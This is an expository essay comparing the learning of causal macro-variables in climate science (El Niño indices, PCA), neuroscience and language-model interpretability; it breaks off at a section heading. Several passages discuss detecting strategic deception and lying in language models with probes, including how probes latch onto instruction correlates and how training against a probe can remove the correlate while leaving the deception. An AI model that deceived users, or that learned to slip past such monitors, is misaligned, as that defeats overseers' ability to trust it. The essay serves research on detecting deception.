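# Learning causal macro-variables in climate science and neuroscience as a guide to finding concepts in AI

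## Microscopic data, macro-variables and concepts in networks

Macro-variables are coarse quantities that summarize many fine-grained ones, called micro-variables. The temperature of a room is a macro-variable of the molecules in it. El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, is a macro-variable of winds and water temperatures over thousands of kilometres. In many sciences, researchers start with fine-grained measurements and have to find the few macro-variables that affect what happens next. The usual methods of causal inference start from a list of well-defined variables and work out which affects which. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, pointed out that climate scientists and neuroscientists often have no such list and must construct it from satellite images or recordings of neurons. Researchers who look inside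 AI systems are in the same position. They can record every number that a language model computes while it writes an answer, and they want to know whether some coarse pattern in those numbers amounts to, say, deception.

One example from each field shows the scale of the data. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, used 13,140 maps of the west-to-east wind over the equatorial Pacific and as many maps of sea surface temperature, covering 1979 to 2014. Each map is a grid of 9 by 55 cells, so a pair of maps holds 990 numbers, although neighbouring cells and consecutive days largely repeat one another. In neuroscience, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 139 mice that turned a small wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. Their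 699 probes (needles lined with electrodes) picked up 621,733 sources of electrical spikes, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for being a single neuron. For language models, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models to questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The models gave half of the answers as an ordinary assistant and half in a role such as that of a conspiracy theorist. Each word of each answer involves many thousands of numbers inside the model.

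### Micro-variables and macro-variables

*What is Causal Feature Learning?*, the guide to CFL, a software package that constructs macro-variables, uses the air in a room as an example. A full description of the air would give the kinetic energy of every particle. But an air conditioner with a thermostat switches on at a certain temperature, regardless of which particles are moving fast, so the temperature is enough to predict when it will switch on. Temperature would be useless for predicting a smoke alarm, since two rooms at 20 °C can contain different amounts of smoke. Whether a macro-variable is good therefore depends on the effect one wants to predict.

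The molecules in a room make up its temperature, whereas the temperature causes the air conditioner to start. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt call the relation between molecules and temperature constitutive. Fixing the state of every molecule also fixes the temperature, but setting the room to 20 °C still allows countless arrangements of the molecules. Because micro-variables make up the macro-variable, a correlation between them is not a discovery. A causal claim has to connect the macro-variable with something outside it, and it has to hold for all the arrangements that share a value. A formal definition needs to state this second condition explicitly.

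### Observing and setting

In *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, Weichwald and Peters (2020) use an experiment with beer to explain causation. Experimenters randomly give people either alcoholic or non-alcoholic beer, and those who drink alcohol react more slowly. This is an intervention because the experimenters set the variable, which beer each person drinks, from outside. Someone who measures reaction times at a party, where guests choose their own drinks, only observes the values that the variable happens to take.

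Suppose that half the guests at the party are tired, that a tired guest takes 500 milliseconds to react and a rested one 400, and that alcohol adds 50 to either. Suppose also that 80% of the tired guests drink beer but only 20% of the rested ones. The drinkers are then mostly tired people, with an average of 530 milliseconds, and the others are mostly rested, with an average of 420. The observer sees a gap of 110 milliseconds. If the host hands out the drinks by lot, both groups contain as many tired people as rested ones, the averages are 500 and 450, and the gap shrinks to the 50 that alcohol really causes. Tiredness is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. With x for the drink, y for the reaction time and h for tiredness, the two quantities are:

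P(y | x) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) P(h | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) P(h)

The two expressions differ only in the last factor. The observer weights tiredness by how often it occurs among people who chose that drink, while the experimenter weights it by how often it occurs among everyone. The notation do(x) marks an intervention. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt write man(x) for an intervention that sets the micro-variables directly.

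Observation is sometimes enough. In an example from Weichwald and Peters, a doctor who wants to diagnose Alzheimer's disease early from a brain scan needs only the probability of the disease given the scan, but a doctor who wants to slow the disease by stimulating the brain needs to know what causes what. They add that causal models may carry over better to new subjects and new days, because the way an effect depends on its direct causes stays the same when something else in the system changes, whereas a correlation can change. For example, if the next party starts at noon, the observer's figure of 110 milliseconds will no longer be right, but the experimenter's 50 will be.

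### El Niño as a macro-variable

In ordinary years the trade winds push warm surface water westward along the equator, from South America towards Asia. According to *What is El Niño?*, a page by the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, this makes the sea about half a metre higher at Indonesia than at Ecuador. Cold water rises from below off South America (upwelling), and the surface there is about 8 °C cooler than off Asia. During an El Niño the trade winds weaken. The thermocline, the boundary between the warm upper water and the cold water beneath, sinks in the east, so upwelling cools the surface less and the eastern Pacific warms. Rain follows the warm water, with floods in Peru and drought in Indonesia and Australia. According to *Understanding ENSO Indices in a Warming Climate* (2026), a briefing by the World Meteorological Organization, warm water in the east weakens the winds further,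 so the ocean and atmosphere reinforce each other. La Niña is the opposite state, with stronger trade winds and a colder eastern Pacific.

This feedback makes it hard to infer causes from the maps. Climate scientists treat the wind as the driver of the temperature pattern, but wind and temperature maps from the same week would also be correlated if the temperature were driving the wind.

Forecasters compress all of this into one number. They average the sea surface temperature over the Niño 3.4 region of the central Pacific (5° N to 5° S, 120° W to 170° W) and compare it with the seasonal normal. Since 1 February 2026, under the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement Implementing a Relative Oceanic Niño Index* (2026), the United States has defined El Niño as a temperature at least 0.5 °C above normal over three consecutive months, after subtracting the average excess of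 the whole tropics. In its discussion of 12 November 2026, the US Climate Prediction Center put the index at +2.5 °C and the chance that the current event will exceed every one since 1950 at about 60%.

An event of that size qualifies under any rule, but weaker events can qualify under one and not another. Australia's weather bureau uses a threshold of 0.8 °C, and the La Niña of 2016/17 just crossed the American threshold but missed the Australian one, although WMO notes that the atmosphere and the regional impacts pointed to a moderate event. The index is thus distinct from the physical process, and Chalupka and colleagues based a test on this distinction in their work on the Pacific maps. They argued that if El Niño is a real macro-variable and not an arbitrary convention, a method that doesn't use the official index should be able to find it in the relation between wind and temperature.

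### Activations, layers, features and probes

A language model continues a text one fragment (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns the text into lists of numbers and passes these through a series of layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write each layer's computation as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽ˡ⁾ is the list produced by layer l, a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the list from the layer before it, and f⁽ˡ⁾ is a function fixed by training. The last list determines the next fragment. The numbers in these lists are the activations, one for each unit of a layer, and they are the network's micro-variables.

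A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, which amounts to a weighted sum of the activations of a layer's units. The Niño 3.4 index is also a weighted sum, with equal weight on every cell inside the box and none on the cells outside. Oceanographers chose the box with some knowledge of the Pacific, whereas a feature's weights usually come from a learning procedure, such as a sparse autoencoder, which produces many features at once. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as any such direction, and hold that further evidence is needed to determine what it means, if anything.

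Researchers who already have a concept in mind can train a probe to detect it. They collect labeled texts (true or false, for instance), record the activations at one layer, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for one label and low for the other. They can then compute the same sum for new texts. Neuroscientists have done this with brain recordings for decades and call the result a decoder, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe in a comparison of the two fields. The standard objection to decoders, that the brain may not use the information an outsider can extract from its neurons, also applies to probes. Meshulam and colleagues found activity correlated with the upcoming movement almost everywhere in the mouse brain. In earlier experiments, silencing regions that looked important for such decisions sometimes had little effect on the animals' behavior.

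### Concepts that matter for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Deception is the usual example of a concept that is especially important for alignment. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This definition is demanding because it involves goals as well as beliefs. Lying is simpler, since the model only has to state something it takes to be false. A lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence, in which case any difference between them is in the activations. A natural candidate for a macro-variable is therefore a state of the network that tracks whether the model takes its statement to be false.

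Like the Niño index, this variable needs a baseline. When a model playing a conspiracy theorist writes that the Moon landing was staged, the claim agrees with the role's beliefs but contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues use the assistant as the baseline. They count a claim as the model's belief if the model makes it consistently over five samples when nothing gives it a reason to lie. One could defend a different baseline, but without one, "false" in the definition has no fixed meaning.

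One reason to want such a state as a causal variable, and not just a reliable correlate of it, is the way researchers obtain examples of lies. In several training sets for lie-detecting probes, the honest answers follow an instruction to be honest and the false ones an instruction to deceive. A probe can then score perfectly by detecting the instruction rather than the lie, and von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes do rely on such correlates.

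Joshi and colleagues use refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, to distinguish the possible claims. If a probe at some layer predicts refusals, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer doesn't necessarily produce it, because something else in an earlier layer may affect both the probe's reading and the refusal. If researchers overwrite the activations and the model starts to refuse, they have shown an effect under the conditions they tested, but not that this is the only mechanism or that it will hold up against new ways of tricking the model.

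Someone who only wants an alarm for deception could reasonably use a probe that doesn't identify the cause, as the doctor does with the brain scan. Such an alarm can work when new cases resemble earlier ones, as the doctor's patients do, but the lies that most worry safety researchers are ones they have no examples of yet. Developers may also want to use the alarm in training, to make deception rarer. If the probe detects only a correlate of deception, training may remove the correlate and leave the deception in place. To catch new kinds of lies or to be useful in training, the probe needs to detect the internal state that causes the deception.

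### What researchers can measure, set and repeat

Access to the micro-variables differs greatly between the three systems. Climate scientists have thermometers, buoys and satellites, but the coverage has gaps. Chalupka and colleagues took their Pacific maps from a reanalysis, a gridded history made by fitting a physical climate model to all the available observations, so some of their data are the model's estimates for places where nobody measured. Neuroscientists sample a small part of the brain at a time. A probe in the mouse experiment yielded 889 units on average, of which 108 were clearly single neurons. Most sessions used two probes, so the brain-wide map combines recordings from many animals. The equipment is improving quickly, and in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels at once,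 across more than 20 regions of the mouse brain. In a network, anyone who has the weights can read every activation exactly. Networks have confounders too, but these are all in the input or earlier layers, where researchers can record them.

The gap between networks and the other two fields is wider still for interventions. The Pacific data are purely observational, since nobody can weaken the trade winds for a month. Chalupka and colleagues suggest experimenting in climate simulations, but these are expensive and their results apply first to the simulated ocean. Neuroscientists can choose what an animal sees and stimulate or silence parts of its brain, but Weichwald and Peters still count the scarcity of interventional data among the two main obstacles in their field, along with finding the right variables. In a network, researchers can set any activation to any value and let the remaining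 layers run.

The three systems also differ in how exactly researchers can repeat an observation. The Pacific has one history, and a 36-year record contains only about five to eighteen swings, however many maps it holds, because each cycle lasts two to seven years. Mice do an average of 645 trials per session, but the trials are not identical, because the animals respond more slowly and make more mistakes towards the end. A language model gives the same answer to the same prompt if it always chooses the most likely next token, which is the setting von Klinski and colleagues used. Researchers can therefore run it twice, change one activation the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

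The network is the easiest of the three to study on all these counts, but researchers know much less about what they are looking for in it. An oceanographer can check a candidate for El Niño against the physics of upwelling and a long series of thermometer readings, but no instrument measures whether a model takes a statement to be false. Smith and colleagues think the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception is the lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and better access to the activations does not solve this.

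Researchers in all three fields work in much the same order. They first have to state what would count as a causal macro-variable. They then construct candidates, either by compressing measurements that vary together or by grouping states that have the same effects, and model how the candidates affect one another. Finally, they try to refute the candidates. They run the method on data that contain no macro-variable to find, intervene on the candidate, test the method on systems where they already know the answer, and check whether the variable holds under conditions absent from the original data.

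## Stating what would count as a causal macro-variable

A thermostat reacts in the same way to every arrangement of air molecules that has the same temperature. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) use this property to define a causal macro-variable. They group micro-states by their effects, and the macro-variable is the label of the current micro-state's group. Researchers using this definition have to choose the effect, but they don't need to supply a list of candidate variables.

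### The causal and observational partitions

Let x be a micro-state, such as a complete image or a complete list of activations, and let Y be the effect. The causal partition puts two micro-states x and x′ in the same group exactly when

P(Y | man(x)) = P(Y | man(x′))

The observational partition uses the probabilities that an onlooker would record, and puts x and x′ in the same group exactly when

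P(Y | x) = P(Y | x′)

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a system is equally often in each of four states, a, b, c and d, and that Y either happens (Y = 1) or doesn't. A hidden variable H is on (H = 1) half the time and influences both the state and Y. The probability of Y is

P(Y=1 | x, H) = base(x) + 0.2H − 0.1

where base(x) is 0.7 for a and b, and 0.3 for c and d. H is on 80% of the time when the system is in state a, 20% of the time in state b, and 50% of the time in c and d. An onlooker who waits for state a therefore sees Y with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.76. An experimenter who puts the system into state a leaves H as it was, on half the time, and gets 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.70.

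| State | P(H=1 given the state) | P(Y=1), state observed | P(Y=1), state set |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The onlooker finds three groups, {a}, {b} and {c, d}, while the experimenter finds two, {a, b} and {c, d}. The onlooker separates a from b only because H is probably on when the system is in state a. To test whether the difference is causal, the experimenter sets the system to each state 400 times and compares how often Y follows. If the observed gap were causal, Y would be 12 percentage points more frequent after a than after b. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a gap of that size would be easy to see. The two rates come out about equal, so the experimenter merges a and b.

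Chalupka and colleagues call the leftover distinction, here between a and b, a spurious correlate. The causal variable and the spurious correlate together contain everything in the micro-state that helps to predict Y. A probe that predicts a network's refusals from its activations learns to approximate the observational partition, so it can pick up spurious correlates too.

### The coarsening theorem

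The experimenter in the example didn't need to test d separately from c. Chalupka and colleagues proved in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, meaning that some observational groups may merge but none has to be split. One experiment per observational group is then enough, which saves few experiments with four states but many when thousands of images fall into a handful of groups.

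In a later paper, Chalupka and colleagues extended the theorem to effects made of many micro-variables. Two outcomes belong to the same group if, for every setting of the cause, one is as likely as the other. In their simulation of 100 neurons responding to images, the image affects only half of the neurons. The other half fall into a shared rhythm about half the time. This rhythm is easy to see in the recordings, but it is equally likely after every image, so recordings that differ only in the rhythm belong to the same group.

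The theorem requires that the variables be discrete, although they can have an enormous number of values, and that the effect not feed back on the cause. The slides for Eberhardt's talk *Causal Macro Variables* add a technical condition on the confounding. In the Pacific, winds and water temperatures drive each other, so researchers must separate cause and effect in time to meet the condition on feedback. A network meets it within a single pass because each layer affects only later ones.

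"Almost always" also has an exact meaning. An onlooker sees the same probability of Y in two states with different causal effects only if the system's parameters satisfy a particular polynomial equation. The solutions of such an equation have zero volume in the space of all parameters, just as a curve has zero area in a plane. In the example, if base(b) were exactly 0.82, the onlooker would see Y with probability 0.76 in both a and b and would put them in one group, even though setting the state to a would give Y a probability of 0.70 and setting it to b would give 0.82.

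An exact coincidence like this is unlikely, but near-coincidences are a practical problem. If base(b) were 0.83, the onlooker's figures would be 0.76 and 0.77, which few data sets are large enough to tell apart, even though the true effects would differ by 13 points. With finite data, the theorem is therefore a good guide to which experiments to do first, but it isn't safe to assume that every state in an observational group has the same effect. A second or third experiment inside each large group would help check this with little extra work.

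The two partitions can also agree while the sizes of the effects differ, because a partition only establishes which distinctions matter. In the previous section's example of the party with beer, both the onlooker and the host would sort the drinks into alcoholic and non-alcoholic, but the onlooker would estimate the effect at 110 milliseconds and the host at 50.

Applied literally to a language model, the definition would put nearly every activation state in a group of its own, because almost any change to the activations slightly changes the probabilities of the next word. For systems in general, Chalupka and colleagues leave it as an empirical question whether there are macro-variables much coarser than the micro-variables. To get useful groups, researchers have to tolerate small differences in the probabilities or choose a coarser effect, such as whether the model refuses a request.

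### Ambiguous manipulations

Once the groups are fixed, the intervention do(C = c) on the macro-variable means setting the micro-variables to any state in group c, since all the states in a group have the same effect.

Many familiar variables fail this test. The standard example, from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004), is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Suppose a patient's total rises from 200 to 220. The risk goes up if the extra 20 is LDL and down if it is HDL, so the effect of raising total cholesterol to 220 is undefined until someone specifies how to raise it. Eberhardt calls total cholesterol over-aggregated. The sum would be a good cause if both components had the same effect on the heart.

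Total cholesterol can still correlate with heart disease in a population where people with high totals mostly have high LDL. That correlation depends on the usual mix of LDL and HDL, so it would fail for a drug that changes the mix. The Niño 3.4 index may have the same problem. Many temperature patterns share the same average, and we would need evidence to know whether they all have the same effect on rainfall in Peru.

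A variable can be a well-defined cause of one effect but an ambiguous cause of another. In the simulated neurons, a horizontal bar in the image triggers a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggers a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. "Contains a vertical bar" is a well-defined cause of the rhythm. It is an ambiguous cause of the pulse, because an image with a vertical bar produces the pulse with probability 0.8 if it also contains a horizontal bar and never otherwise.

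A feature that researchers label "deception" could have this defect. Suppose it combines two states, one in which the model tries to mislead the user and one in which it writes dialogue for a dishonest character. Turning the feature down might then make the model more honest in some contexts and only worse at fiction in others. An average effect over many prompts would hide this, just as an average over patients hides the difference between LDL and HDL.

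### Causal abstraction

A causal partition describes one cause and one effect, but researchers often hypothesize that a system carries out a procedure with several steps. Causal abstraction is the usual standard for judging whether a coarse model of those steps is correct. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues formulated its central condition in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed stricter versions in 2019.

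The definition uses two maps. The state map τ translates each state of the detailed system L into a state of the coarse model H. The intervention map ω translates each permitted intervention i on L into an intervention on H. The coarse model is an abstraction of the system if, for every permitted i,

τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

Intervening on the detailed system and then coarsening the result must give the same answer as coarsening first and then intervening on the coarse model. Total cholesterol fails this test too, because a coarse model makes a single prediction for a total of 220, while the body can respond to that total in at least two ways.

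*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the condition with a small network that receives four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The coarse model has three steps. B₁ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ match, B₂ is 1 if x₃ and x₄ match, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. The network represents B₁ with two units together, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if x₁ and x₂ match. Otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. The state map therefore sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂. Two more units represent B₂ in the same way, using x₃ and x₄. The later layers produce a positive output if exactly one pair matches and zero otherwise, so the state map translates an output of zero into C = 1.

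For the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs and the second matches, so C is 0. If we set h₁ and h₂ to 0 and let the rest of the network run, its output falls to zero, which translates into C = 1. In the coarse model, B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1 for this input. Setting B₁ to 1 makes it equal to B₂, so C is also 1. The coarse model is an abstraction of the network only if the two results agree for every input and every permitted intervention.

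*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't reveal where in the network a variable is. Beckers and Halpern's constructive version adds this location by assigning each coarse variable its own block of micro-variables, with no overlaps, and computing the variable from that block alone. In the example, h₁ and h₂ are the block for B₁.

Trained networks rarely have units that match the coarse model's variables this directly. Geiger and colleagues describe a network, trained on a version of this matching task, in which no set of units corresponded to B₁ or B₂. The variables appeared only after the activations were rotated, which replaces the individual units with new axes, each a weighted sum of units. This transformation is called an alignment map. Researchers usually learn it from data by copying part of the activations from one run into another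 and adjusting the map until the network's output matches the coarse model's prediction.

### The triviality objection

The alignment map is risky because a flexible enough map can supply structure that the network lacks. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a different circuit for the matching task, in which one component, D₁, compares the first pair and another, D₂, works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. No component compares the second pair. But an analyst can define B₂ as 1 when D₁ equals D₂, and B₂ will always have the right value, because the final answer and the first comparison together determine the second comparison. The analyst can even "intervene" on B₁, although this requires changing how D₂ works as well as the value of D₁.

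Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then almost any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- every layer preserves all the information about the input
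- every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output
- the steps of the algorithm fit into the layers in the right order
- the network gives the correct answers

These are mild assumptions for a large model. The proof uses the second one. If no information is lost, each input has its own point in the space of activations, and the map can assign that point whatever value the algorithm's variable should have, like a lookup table. Some combinations of values arise only when researchers intervene, and the map can match these to activations that happen to lead to the required output.

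The theorem only shows that such maps exist, so the experiments matter more for practice. Sutter and colleagues replaced part of a network's activations with those from another input, then scored each map by how often the network gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. On a matching task with two possible answers, a non-linear map reached over 80% in an untrained network with random weights. They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task and the untrained models couldn't do it, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. This result goes beyond the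 theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

The most worrying result comes from a network whose algorithm was known. The network had to decide whether (p and q) or (q and r) is true, where p, q and r each state that two inputs match. One algorithm computes the two bracketed terms and then combines them. Another first computes "p or r" and then combines it with q. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to represent the steps of the first algorithm in its second layer. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored nearly perfectly there and the second scored about 75%. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, the first algorithm scored about 65% with linear maps, and both scored perfectly with non-linear maps. A researcher who had only the non-linear scores could not have told which algorithm the network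 was using.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection in philosophy around 1990. They argued that ordinary objects implement almost any program if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. Causal conditions seemed to solve this, because an object would have to respond correctly to interventions as well as pass through the right states. The theorem shows that causal conditions are not enough when the mapping is unrestricted.

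The causal partition avoids this problem because it involves no free map. Once the micro-states and the effect are fixed, there is only one causal partition. But even an untrained network has a causal partition, and the partition only identifies which states lead to which outputs. It can't show that the network reaches an output through an internal belief or goal, and hypotheses about deception are usually claims of this kind.

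### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is to restrict the map, usually to linear ones such as rotations. In the experiments with names, the scores of linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's own progress fairly closely and were nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. The restriction depends on the assumption that the network stores the variable linearly. Small recurrent networks are known to store sequences non-linearly, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether the linear maps they fit between brain recordings and models are too permissive or too restrictive.

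*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. With a slightly more expressive map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that when a correct map exists, it isn't unique. Two teams can therefore find different maps for the same variable without either having made a mistake.

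One could instead allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. This fits another of the results on names, in which simpler and simpler non-linear maps were enough for a perfect score as the 410-million-parameter model trained. The complexity of the map that a network needs is therefore informative in itself. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy should justify another layer in the map, and researchers who worked on probes argued about the same problem for years without resolving it. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners tend to settle on the same macro-variables, would give some reason to expect simple maps, but it is unproven.

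Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalization. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under an unrestricted map, because the map lets researchers control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they don't think such a claim explains much unless it also predicts what the network will do on new inputs, and a lookup table gives no predictions for inputs that aren't in it.

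There is some evidence that this works. Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. The non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored perfectly on the trained one, where the linear map also did reasonably well. Using new names mattered because the earlier perfect scores on untrained models also came from sentences the map had not seen, but those sentences contained familiar names.

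This is the most useful reply, because researchers can apply it without agreeing on how networks store information. But the experiment with new names compared a trained network with an untrained one, whereas a safety researcher deciding whether a model is lying or mistaken needs to compare two rival algorithms in the same trained network. For now, it seems sensible to start with a linear map, report how the score changes with more flexible maps, and test them all on inputs that differ from the training data in some way that matters.

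### Causal emergence and dynamical independence

Another criterion, causal emergence, comes from the study of complex systems. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2013. They set a system to each of its states equally often and measure how many bits of information the chosen state gives about the next one. If a coarse description of the system scores higher than the detailed one, the macro-level is causally emergent.

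Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it jumps to one of those three at random, and the fourth always leads back to itself. If the system is set to each of the four states equally often, the chosen state gives 0.81 bits of information about the next state. Merging the first three into a single state leaves two states that each lead to themselves, and setting those equally often gives 1 bit. The coarse description therefore scores higher. It is also the causal partition, because the first three states have identical effects.

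The gain, however, comes from a change in the experiment. The detailed version sets the system to the fourth state a quarter of the time, and the coarse version does so half the time. If one keeps the original proportions, the coarse description also scores 0.81 bits, so merging the states preserves the causal information without adding any. Chalupka and colleagues object that the approach loses the distinction between observing and intervening. It treats all data as if they came from experiments, so an analyst who applied it to records of the Pacific could mistake confounding for causation.

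Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth's dynamical independence (2023) is a criterion for processes that unfold in time. A macro-variable is dynamically independent if adding the micro-variables' past to its own past doesn't improve predictions of its future. The merged state in the example qualifies, because knowing which of the first three states the system was in doesn't help predict whether it will leave the group. The Niño 3.4 index alone probably doesn't qualify, because forecasters can predict it better if they also know how much heat is stored below the surface.

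Dynamical independence is a good criterion for finding patterns whose future can be predicted from their own past, and researchers can apply it to recordings without intervening. But a pattern can be perfectly predictable in this way and affect nothing else, like the rhythm in the simulated neurons that did not respond to the image. The criterion also excludes variables that depend heavily on outside detail. A good variable for deception could easily fail this test, because whether a model is being deceptive should depend on the particulars of the conversation, and a single new sentence from the user may change the answer.

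## Compressing the data by shared variation

A map of the Pacific or a layer's activations almost never repeat exactly, so researchers can't measure the effect of each micro-state. Most first compress the measurements into a smaller set of numbers and look for macro-variables there. Compression works because many measurements rise and fall together. When the trade winds weaken, hundreds of grid cells in the eastern Pacific warm at about the same time, and one number can describe most of the change. But measurements can vary together for many reasons, and the patterns compression produces often look more meaningful than they are.

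### Principal components

The standard method, principal component analysis (PCA), looks for the weighted sum of the measurements that varies most. Let C be the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of measurements varies together, and let w be a list of weights, one per measurement, whose squares add up to 1. The weighted sum then has variance wᵀCw. The weights that make this variance as large as possible satisfy

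C w = λ w

A list of weights with this property is an eigenvector of C, meaning that multiplying it by C only rescales it. The scaling factor λ, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the weighted sum. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines each further component as the direction at right angles to the earlier ones that captures the most remaining variance. There can be as many components as measurements, but researchers usually keep only the first few.

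Climate scientists call the lists of weights empirical orthogonal functions, or EOFs. An EOF has one weight per grid cell, so it is a map. The weighted sum for each month gives an index like the one for El Niño. In neuroscience, the measurements are the firing rates of neurons. Two or three components describe the population state, a point that moves as the animal sees a stimulus, decides and acts. Neuroscientists often interpret the shape of its path, for example by taking a loop as a sign that the neurons generate a rhythm.

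### Three stations in a row

PCA can produce patterns that no separate process made. For example, suppose three weather stations stand in a row. The reading at the middle station is half the reading at the first plus random noise, and the reading at the third is half the reading at the middle plus random noise. If the readings at each station have a variance of 1, neighbours correlate at 0.5 and the two ends at 0.25, so the rows of C are (1, 0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.5, 1).

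The weights (1, 0, −1) are an eigenvector. Multiplying them by the first row gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, by the second 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and by the third 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. These results are 0.75 times the original weights, so the eigenvalue is 0.75, and this pattern accounts for 25% of the total variance of 3. The other two eigenvectors have equal weights at the ends, (a, b, a), so they satisfy 1.25a + 0.5b = λa and a + b = λb. Eliminating a and b gives λ² − 2.25λ + 0.75 = 0, whose solutions are about 1.84 and 0.41.

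| Pattern | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-signed | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.84 | 61% |
| See-saw | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Three-part | 0.45 | −0.77 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 14% |

The only structure in the data is that neighbouring stations tend to resemble each other. Someone who took each pattern for a process would wrongly conclude that one process moves the whole region, another pushes the two ends in opposite directions, and a third moves the middle against both ends. The second pattern is especially misleading because the two ends are positively correlated. It arises because the patterns must be at right angles, and since the first has the same sign everywhere, every later one needs both signs.

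The patterns also depend on where the researcher draws the boundary. If we leave out the third station, PCA gives a one-signed pattern with 75% of the variance and a see-saw between stations 1 and 2 with 25%. Station 2 had no part in the see-saw when all three stations were included. With many stations in a row, the patterns are waves, each with more changes of sign than the last, like the harmonics of a violin string.

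### Rotation

Climate scientists often rotate the components to get patterns that are easier to interpret. Rotation keeps the space that the chosen patterns span but picks new axes within it. According to *Empirical Orthogonal Function (EOF) Analysis and Rotated EOF Analysis* in NCAR's Climate Data Guide, the most common method is varimax, which makes large weights larger and small ones smaller. Varimax tends to replace patterns that cover the whole map with regional ones.

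For the three stations, varimax rotates the first two patterns by 45 degrees, giving (0.88, 0.45, −0.12) and its mirror image (−0.12, 0.45, 0.88), each with 43% of the variance. The see-saw has disappeared, but the new patterns seem to show two regional processes, one at each end, which are no more real than the see-saw was. If we keep all three patterns before rotating, varimax returns the three individual stations. The Climate Data Guide notes that the number of patterns to keep is arbitrary and that the results may still depend on the boundary.

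Rotation is more convincing when there is independent evidence for the regions. The warming during an El Niño can peak in the eastern or the central Pacific, and Panahi and Bracco (2026) use a pair of indices in *LatENSO v1.0* to tell the two types apart. The indices come from the first two components of sea surface temperature, turned by 45 degrees:

E = (PC1 − PC2)/√2

C = (PC1 + PC2)/√2

A high E indicates an El Niño that peaks in the eastern Pacific, and a high C indicates one that peaks in the central Pacific. Neither PC1 nor PC2 alone corresponds to a type of event.

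### Disputed climate modes

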